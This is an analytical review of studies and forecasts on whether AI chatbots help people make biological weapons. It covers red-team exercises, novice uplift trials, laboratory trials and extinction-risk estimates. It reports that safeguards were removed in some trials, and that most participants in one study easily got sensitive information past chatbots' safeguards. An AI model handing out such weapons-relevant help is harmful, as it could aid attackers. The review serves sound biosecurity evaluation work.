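|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT exercise, June 2023 | Three groups of three or four non-scientists | None | In place on some chatbots | None stated |
| Hackathon, October 2023 | 17 people with mixed knowledge of biology | None | Removed from one of two versions | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND red teams, January 2024 | 12 main teams of three | Four teams | In place | Gifts to RAND and its own income |
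| OpenAI trial, January 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Half of each group | Removed for biologists only | OpenAI itself |

None of these studies compared novices using an open-weight model without safeguards with novices using only the internet. A government deciding whether to restrict such models would have wanted that comparison most.

### "Literally Google"

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the sceptics, told Politico in December 2023 that this was "stuff that you can literally Google and find online".

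The two controlled studies mostly support Raji's view for the models of the time. RAND's researchers found no chatbot answer that gave a team an important advantage beyond what the internet offered. One team said its chatbot saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. They noted that biological attacks were still rare, and suspected that getting laboratory access and practical skill was a bigger obstacle than finding information.

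Gopal and colleagues answered that convenience changes what people do. Anyone can learn to build a website from free web pages, but many more people will have one if a chatbot writes it for them. A malicious person who learns in an afternoon that a plan is feasible may also be more likely to try it. A trial with a control group can test part of this reasonable argument, because a more convenient tool should produce better or faster work. In OpenAI's trial, people with GPT-4 visited fewer web pages but did not finish sooner. No study tested whether chatbots make people more willing to try such a plan.

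### Which claims went too far?

The worst overstatement was in the MIT paper, which predicted from three groups' reports that pandemic viruses would become widely accessible. Policy writers then made it worse by citing the paper as if it had measured how much chatbots help people make biological weapons. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy also funded, used the paper in an overview of catastrophic risks.

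The hackathon paper said its findings "demonstrate" that releasing the parameters of sufficiently powerful future models will spread the ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The findings did demonstrate that people can remove safeguards, but the claim about future models was a forecast. The paper's main proposal was more careful than this language suggests. It called for developers who release a model's parameters to be liable for any catastrophe the model contributes to, and to carry insurance, which would be cheap if tests showed that the model was harmless. Critics asked why the same rule shouldn't apply to search engines, or to anyone who publishes a book.

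The government was more cautious than most of the researchers. The executive order described what a dangerous model might be able to do, without claiming that any model could do it, and mostly required companies to report. *Public Safety*, a later review of open-weight models by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), said only that they "could potentially exacerbate" the risk. A government can reasonably collect information about a danger before anyone has proved it, but a ban on open-weight models would have needed much better evidence than anyone had published by the end of 2023.

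Three more groups of students, working for the same hour with search engines and no chatbots, would have given the MIT exercise a control group at little expense. It would still have been far too small to detect a modest effect, but it might have made the authors more careful about their conclusions. In a comment on 1a3orn's essay, an employee of SecureBio wrote that they would be "very excited" to see the hackathon repeated with a group that had no chatbot.

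## What have later studies of AI and biological weapons found?

Since 2023, researchers have run the comparisons that the early studies lacked, using much better models. Some studies test only what a model knows. In others, novices answer questions or write plans with and without a chatbot, and one large trial put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Models do extremely well on the written tests, but access to a model makes less difference the closer a study gets to hands-on work.

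### Models beat virologists on paper

In the spring of 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The questions are meant to test knowledge that virologists pick up in the lab and that a person couldn't look up. An answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a critique from Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026).

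Newer models routinely beat experts on such tests. One related test covers pathogens that biosecurity specialists chose for their potential as weapons. Every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) beat the expert score on that test, with results between 48.3% and 61%.

Models do worse when they have to produce an answer instead of recognising one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models it compared beat the human average of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. But when asked to explain how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure, without multiple-choice options, none matched the median score of 42% among 19 PhD scientists.

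AI agents also struggle to choose what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects, up to the point where the laboratory had to make a decision. The two best agents met about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge but had failed to use it. The criteria came from the laboratories' actual decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible idea.

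Ho and Berg argue that these tests are more useful when models fail them, because a model that can't answer the questions is probably little help to an attacker, while passing doesn't establish that a model would help one. Some of the tests are also artificial. In one, models must spot errors planted in published procedures, although a real attacker could read the correct version.

Newer models have not scored higher on every test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, includes 33 questions about biological weapons. The model beat experts on 17 of them, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for concern.

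### Novices with a chatbot

The same card describes the trial that did the most to change Anthropic's safeguards. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for obtaining a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups. But every participant made at least one critical mistake, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

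Anthropic divided one average by the other and got an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided beforehand that anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that 5 times would create significant additional risk. The result was below the 2.8 limit, but close enough that Anthropic said it could not rule out the danger. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the fivefold threshold made sense.

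Anthropic released the model under "AI Safety Level 3", a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Software now monitors conversations and blocks a narrow class of answers about such weapons, and tighter security protects the model from theft. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined that the model needed these protections. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more certain when he told TIME that the model had performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Both statements can be true, because a model can be much more helpful than Google and still leave its user with a plan that fails.

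OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It gave the system its "High" rating for biology, which is meant for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so. Transformer reported that in December 2025 OpenAI still described a newer model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of that ability.

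Few companies had published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it assessed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It evidently leaves out older work such as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

A broader trial, released in February 2026, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Most of its authors worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with chatbots and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each.

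The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with chatbots (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the chatbots, even though the chatbots still had their safeguards.

The multiple sounds more impressive than the scores behind it. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with a chatbot were still wrong about five times in six. The comparison is also a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. But the effect is too large to dismiss. In early 2024, neither RAND nor OpenAI found that chatbots gave a clear advantage over the internet on desk-based tasks, and two years later the advantage was clear.

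The chatbots often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. The novices evidently ignored good answers or asked poor questions. This suggests that the trial understates what a more skilled user could get from the same models, and that telling the novices to just use the chatbot would have improved their scores.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these studies involved laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial for the research non-profit Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It was far larger than earlier laboratory studies, which they say had ten participants or fewer. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use the best models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and half to use the internet alone.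 Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus, using a harmless virus.

The design addresses most of the complaints about the 2023 studies. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain a weak result.

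The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the chatbots made no detectable difference.

With so few successes, one or two lucky people could have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they also pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. Their best estimate was that chatbots make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

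In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. It did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% compared with 18%). People with chatbots also tended to get further before failing.

Before the results were known, biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with chatbots and 12% without. They overestimated success in both groups. Their forecast also implied that chatbots would make success about 2.25 times as likely, which is near the top of the range consistent with the trial data. They probably overestimated the chatbots' effect, but the trial can't rule out their estimate.

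The funders were the Frontier Model Forum, which the big AI companies set up; Sentinel Bio, which pays for biosecurity work; and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. AI companies would generally prefer a small effect, while a biosecurity funder might find a large one more useful, so funding from both is more reassuring than funding from either alone.

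| Trial | Participants | Result with a model, against internet only | Uncertainty | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Plans scored 63%, against 25% | 13 points either way on each score | Anthropic |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate on written problems | 2.63 to 6.87 times | Run by Scale AI and SecureBio |
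| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | 5.2% finished the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% | Pooled estimate of 0.74 to 2.62 times | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation |

### Why the results disagree

The usual explanation is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to put into words and mostly learned by doing. A chatbot can describe how to keep a sample sterile, but the novice still has to do it by hand. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, probably because it let them watch somebody work. Those with chatbots also lost confidence in them between the second week and the eighth, while those without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

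But the hands-on tasks varied in difficulty. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Most people in both groups failed to assemble DNA, even though that task begins with a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer.

In November 2026, staff at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks to find out why chatbots hadn't helped novices in the lab (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They found that many people in the chatbot group had requested the right materials for the DNA task along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had credited 56 people with choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so the lab work itself had seemed to be the obstacle. But only 29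 had set up an attempt that could have worked, and the 12 successes were 41% of those, compared with 21% of the original 56.

The chatbots had given a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it doesn't measure that effect. The 29 people who got the computer work right may have been the more careful ones, in which case correct advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests.

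Trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site's participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2025. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so its results will nearly always describe a model that people have stopped using. Applying the null result to today's models means assuming that the improvement since then makes no difference in the laboratory, which seems unlikely. But no trial of that size shows that today's models give a big uplift.

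### What changed at RAND?

RAND's January 2024 experiment found no measurable benefit from using chatbots to plan an attack. At the end of 2025, RAND published a paper by Brent and McKelvey whose title states that current models increase the risk of biological weapons. Improvements in the models may not explain the different conclusions.

The models had improved, but the method had changed at least as much. The 2024 study compared teams with and without chatbots, whereas Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024 and reported that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They tested no novices and had no comparison group limited to the internet, so the paper doesn't measure uplift. They also knew enough to recognise an accurate answer, an advantage Active Site's participants lacked.

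They also argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to build a bomb, and say that most of what makes such projects succeed can be put into words. The example shows that a determined amateur can learn practical skills alone, but it is a single case, and a bomb-maker who failed would be much less likely to appear in a paper.

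Brent and McKelvey concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Hong and colleagues later published a trial in which newer chatbots did not help novices complete a simpler version of the work. Brent and McKelvey may still be right about users with some training, whom the trial did not include. Their paper's evidence about novices is limited because, like the 2023 MIT exercise, it had no comparison group.

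RAND's more recent work is narrower. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can begin to operate specialist biology software, which "could lower expertise barriers". The funding came through the Audacious Project, which gathers large gifts from several donors. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings.

### Skill, materials and motive

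Sceptics have always had arguments besides the claim that the information can be found with a Google search. Ho and Berg raise two further objections that company tests barely address. They argue that making a biological weapon takes physical skill, and that it takes a virology laboratory, which is expensive to build and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. Active Site's trial did not test the laboratory obstacle at all, because it gave all participants an equipped laboratory.

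In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio staff dispute the argument about skill in Jia, Bostock and Mak. They divide tacit knowledge into basic techniques, which a person can learn in days or weeks, and expert judgment, which takes years. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic techniques. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and that thousands of school and university students compete each year to engineer organisms.

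The large number of people who can do laboratory work is also the best evidence for the sceptics' argument about motive. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in these sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If so many people have the skill, attacks may be rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to carry one out. Steph Batalis of CSET, whose main funder has been Open Philanthropy, makes this point, as does David Manheim, who asks why there is so little terrorism of any kind.

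Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasonably answers that the people with the skill and the people with the motive are mostly different people, and that a good enough model would give the skill to those who have only the motive. Even a tiny fraction of a billion users is a lot of people. But the forecast then depends on how many would-be attackers are held back only by a lack of skill, and there are fewer than about two dozen recorded biological attacks from which to estimate that number.

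Ho and Berg reviewed this evidence in June 2025 and concluded that company tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its safeguards, because the tests could not rule the danger out. Their employer is a large grantee of Coefficient Giving, but they criticised several of the movement's favourite tests. They also suggested that companies have an incentive to under-test or under-report, since finding a danger means extra work and delay.

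### Where things stood in late 2026

The companies' statements have become much less guarded. In June 2026, Anthropic said that without safeguards its Mythos 5 model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In August, it wrote in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that its public model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. By September, it rated Mythos 5.1 as able to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

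Within sixteen months, Anthropic had gone from saying it could not rule out that its models helped novices to treating that help as a fact, and the dispute had shifted to experts. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably could not replace rare experts. However, it criticised the evidence because much of it came from a small group of specialists, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them had assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic also did not disclose any outside check of its biological and chemical assessment before release, though it had arranged one for other risks.

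Company tests have changed accordingly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2, which includes a test of whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments and a simulation in which it runs laboratory work on its own. Both concern the model's ability to do research itself, whether or not a novice is using it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, now tests whether AI agents can rebuild specialist biology tools whose developers have withheld some details (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, AISI, 2026). If agents can, withholding those details gives less protection against misuse.

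Some evidence also comes from actual use. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic said it could not easily judge the users' intent, and that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases mainly concerned research linked to foreign states, rather than the lone amateur considered in the 2023 papers.

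SecureBio helped produce much of this evidence. It wrote the best-known virology test, supplied questions and tasks to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped run the trial by Zhang and colleagues, reanalysed Active Site's data with RAND and worked on the British government's evaluation. It is also a grantee of Open Philanthropy. A funder's views can do little to affect scores on a multiple-choice test, because the answers are fixed. They could more easily affect which questions people ask and how they interpret the scores, so it would help if a group with no stake in how serious the danger appears designed some of the tests.

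The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that key evidence about attackers and the technical obstacles they face remains confidential to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust, as they did in 2023.

### Were the warnings of 2023 right?

People who warned that AI would make biological attacks easier were right about the direction of the risk. In 2023, Anthropic predicted that within two or three years, models without safeguards would probably speed up an attacker a lot, and by its own assessment this has happened. Written trials support the prediction for tasks done at a desk. Novices with chatbots now do far better on hard biology questions than novices with Google, so Raji's objection that a chatbot only repeats what people can find on Google is out of date, though it was fair at the time.

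The warnings were alarming because of the claim, made by Soice and colleagues in 2023, that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible. That claim is still unproven. For it to be true, people without training would have to do the physical work, obtain the materials and want to cause a pandemic. The one large trial of the physical work found no clear benefit from using AI models, but the models it tested are now well over a year old. Nobody has tested the other two conditions, and an ethical experiment could hardly test them.

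The MIT exercise remains poor evidence, even though some of its predictions now look better given later results. It would have come out the same if later models had proved no more helpful than a search engine.

The government's response has held up better than the research behind it. Biden's reporting rules made sense for a danger that was plausible but had not been measured, but Trump revoked them four months before Anthropic decided it could no longer rule the danger out. The case for restricting a future open-weight model as capable as Mythos 5 is much stronger than the case for a ban was in 2023.

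Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve. Including trained biologists would be especially useful, because most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about them than about novices, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with them. If novices finish the core tasks as rarely as they did in 2025, a trial will need roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate, about four times as many per group as Active Site had.

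## How well founded are the estimates of catastrophe?

Even a perfect trial of how much chatbots help novices would not establish the likelihood of a catastrophe, which also depends on how far a disease would spread and how well governments would respond. Nobody has seen an engineered pandemic kill millions, or an AI system permanently escape human control, so there is no past rate to use. People have instead estimated the risk by extrapolating from smaller events, multiplying guesses together in a model, polling experts, or paying forecasters to debate one another.

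### Three estimates for engineered pandemics

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses three methods to estimate the chance that a biological weapon or a laboratory accident ends humanity.

One estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. People who attend such a conference probably worry more than most about these risks, and the survey did not correct for who chose to answer.

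Millett and Snyder-Beattie based another estimate on a model of laboratory accidents. They started with an estimate by the firm Gryphon Scientific that American research on dangerous pathogens has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting chance of human extinction is between one in 60 million and one in 1.25 million each year.

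The last method extrapolates from past attacks. Casualties in terrorism roughly follow a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an attack rarer by the same factor. For biological and chemical terrorism, that factor is about three. If the pattern holds even for the largest attacks, about one in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of those that large lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.5 in a million.

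The estimate extends the line very far, from attacks that hurt thousands of people at the largest to a catastrophe affecting billions. Many of the casualties in those attacks were injuries rather than deaths. The paper's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that used nerve gas, which killed few of the people it hurt and can't spread like an infection.

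The three methods give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 10,000, from about one chance in 5,000 a year to one in 60 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present the figures as rough first guesses. They add that the uncertainty is not reassuring, because someone who has misjudged a tiny probability may well have put it far too low. This argument is correct, but it applies equally to any disaster anyone can describe.

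Open Philanthropy was interested in the subject before the paper appeared. Good Ventures' *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* records a grant of $115,652 in September 2016 for Millett's work at the Oxford institute. The grant was for Millett's biosecurity work in general, and the record doesn't mention this paper. Snyder-Beattie later ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme.

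### Thirty-six attacks in fifty years

Sceptics often point to the record of actual attacks. RAND's January 2024 report on chatbots cited a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years used a biological weapon, and gave the share as 0.0001%. The correct figure is 0.017%, about 170 times higher. The error seems to come from truncating the fraction, 0.00017, to 0.0001 and adding a percent sign without multiplying by 100.

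The corrected share is still tiny. The 36 attacks killed nine people in all, and at least half of the attacks killed nobody. Laboratory veterans whom Olvera interviewed in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity* thought biological weapons were hard to make and doubted that AI would soon change this as much as people fear.

States have done much more harm with biological weapons than terrorists have. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000, including a Japanese attack in China that started an outbreak estimated to have killed 30,000 people.

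The terrorism record is good evidence that small attacks are rare, but much weaker evidence about large ones. If the yearly chance of a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people were 1.5%, there would still be a 47% chance of seeing none in fifty years. If the yearly chance were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be 86%. Fifty years without such an attack are therefore consistent with either figure, and nearly all of those years came before chatbots could explain virology.

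### Ord's one in thirty

The best-known estimate is much higher than most of these. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 10,000 from natural pandemics, and one in 10 from AI. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, so these figures should be somewhat higher than estimates of extinction alone. But one in 30 is more than 200 times the power-law estimate for terrorism over a century. Ord, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Millett, based the one in 30 on judgment rather than a formula.

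The philosopher David Thorstad has written a long series of posts arguing that effective altruists exaggerate catastrophic risks. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) objects that Ord's chapter contains almost no argument for its estimate of the risk. Ord describes laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme, the falling cost of biotechnology and Aum Shinrikyo, but sceptical experts already know about all of these and remain sceptical.

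Thorstad also objects to Ord's choice of details. Ord mentions that the Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague, but he leaves out a leading specialist's judgment that in twenty years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also writes that Aum wanted to destroy humanity, which Thorstad says is false. Even if Ord is right about Aum, a group's wish to kill everyone is no evidence that cheaper biotechnology will enable it to do so.

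Thorstad's case has weak points too. Thorstad argues that one in 10,000 is too high for natural pandemics because nobody expects 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include one that ends civilisation. A reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID. The same reader added that biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is now, and that no evidence about 2085 can exist yet. Another reader complained that Thorstad's claim about "most experts" relied on a few papers and panels.

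Thorstad shows that Ord's estimate of one in 30 is an intuition. Calling it an exaggeration would also require some idea of the true figure, which Thorstad has no better way of measuring than Ord does.

### Why a tiny probability can win the argument

These small numbers matter because longtermists multiply them by the number of people who might ever live. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper gives enough information to work out how much the result depends on these numbers.

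In "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagine spending $250 billion over a century to bring every country's health system up to international standards, and assume that this would cut the risk of extinction by 1%. If Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for 1.6 million years, extinction would destroy about 10^16 years of life. Multiplying the chance of extinction by 1% and by 10^16 gives the average number of years of life saved. Dividing $250 billion by that number gives the cost of saving each year.

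The last column below repeats the sum for the eight billion people now alive, with fifty years left for each.

| Chance of extinction this century | Cost per year of life, with future people | Cost per year of life, living people only |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 cents | About $3,100 |
| 0.02% | $12.50 | About $310,000 |
| 0.0002% | $1,250 | About $31 million |

Bed nets cost about $100 per year of life saved, assuming the $5,000 per life implied by Pinker's objection to AI safety spending and fifty years per life. If the chance of extinction is 2% and future people count, the health programme is 800 times better value than nets. At 0.02% it is still eight times better value, but at 0.0002% nets are more than twelve times better value than the programme. All three probabilities lie within Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range.

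If only living people count, nets are better value in every row of the table. The programme would still be reasonable at 2%, since rich countries often pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reach a similar result when they discount future benefits. The spending is then worthwhile if the yearly risk is above about one in 10,000, but two of their three methods estimate a yearly risk far below that.

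The number of years of life at stake may also be smaller than 10^16. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations ignore *background risk*, the danger that something else ends humanity later. Ord puts the total risk for the coming century at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries after this one, or 500 years instead of 1.6 million. The 12.5 cents in the table would become $250, and nets would be more cost-effective even at the highest probability.

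A very pessimistic view of the future weakens the case for preventing any one disaster. Ord avoids this problem by arguing that the present danger is temporary, and that humanity will be much safer if it gets through. That may be true, but the calculation then depends on a second unmeasured quantity, the level of risk after the present danger has passed.

### A tournament of forecasters

The most careful attempt to improve on one person's judgment was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, is known for studying who predicts well. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. They made forecasts, argued in teams and could earn money for good predictions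 and persuasive reasoning.

Effective altruist money pays for much of the Forecasting Research Institute's work. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a grant of $10.08 million, and Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists two more worth $6.3 million. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in a Stanford student newspaper, Wang (2026) cites the institute's own disclosures to say that Coefficient Giving supplies most of its funds.

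The table gives each group's median forecast. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
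| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups' estimates are well below Ord's, though his definition is broader. The institute published superforecasts that critics of the movement can cite, which is some evidence against the idea that the grants were meant to produce frightening numbers.

The specialists' figures for pathogens deserve little weight. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams, reports that they come from seven people. The tournament began with 14 biology specialists, many of them graduate students, and half did not answer the final survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, recruited partly among people who study existential risk. A reader of its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the full report's finding that 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

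The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological attack, whether by a state or anyone else, would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Either they expected the danger to come after 2050, from an accident, or from an AI acting on its own, or they never connected the two answers, a possibility that Williams raises.

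The tournament would normally have exposed such a contradiction, because participants had to explain their forecasts to each other. But they gave the extinction figures for pathogens in separate surveys, without written reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, attributes this to funders' concerns that the discussion could produce dangerous information. Those concerns are understandable, but as a result nobody in the tournament had to defend the most disputed biological estimate.

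The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, which is plausible, but even a hundredfold effect would be as large as the gap between the two groups' estimates for pathogens.

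Four months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when any embarrassing result was far enough away. Those most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but ordinary short-run ones.

Short-run results haven't settled which group to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and that neither group did better than simply extending the current trend. Forecasters who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

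The exception was AI progress, which both groups underestimated. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. This weakens a sceptical forecast that depends on AI developing slowly, though it doesn't prove that the specialists are right about extinction. The superforecasters who answered a later survey put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if AI that can fully replace human workers arrives by 2070.

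### How much does AI add to the risk of an epidemic?

The institute's later work covers smaller, nearer-term disasters, which makes it more useful for policy. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates by 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Its 13 authors include Emily Soice, who led the 2023 MIT classroom exercise.

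The median expert gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

If their answers are taken literally, the experts should then have put the risk at 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the responses to a similar question that the institute put a few months later to 77 forecasters and experts, most of them specialists in biosecurity or virology. The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars. The second group may have been less worried, or people may raise their estimates when asked to imagine a capability but give it little weight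 once it arrives.

The middle half of those answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After the participants learned that chatbots had not clearly helped novices in Active Site's laboratory trial, the median slipped to 0.2% and the answers moved closer together, so the participants did at least respond to evidence.

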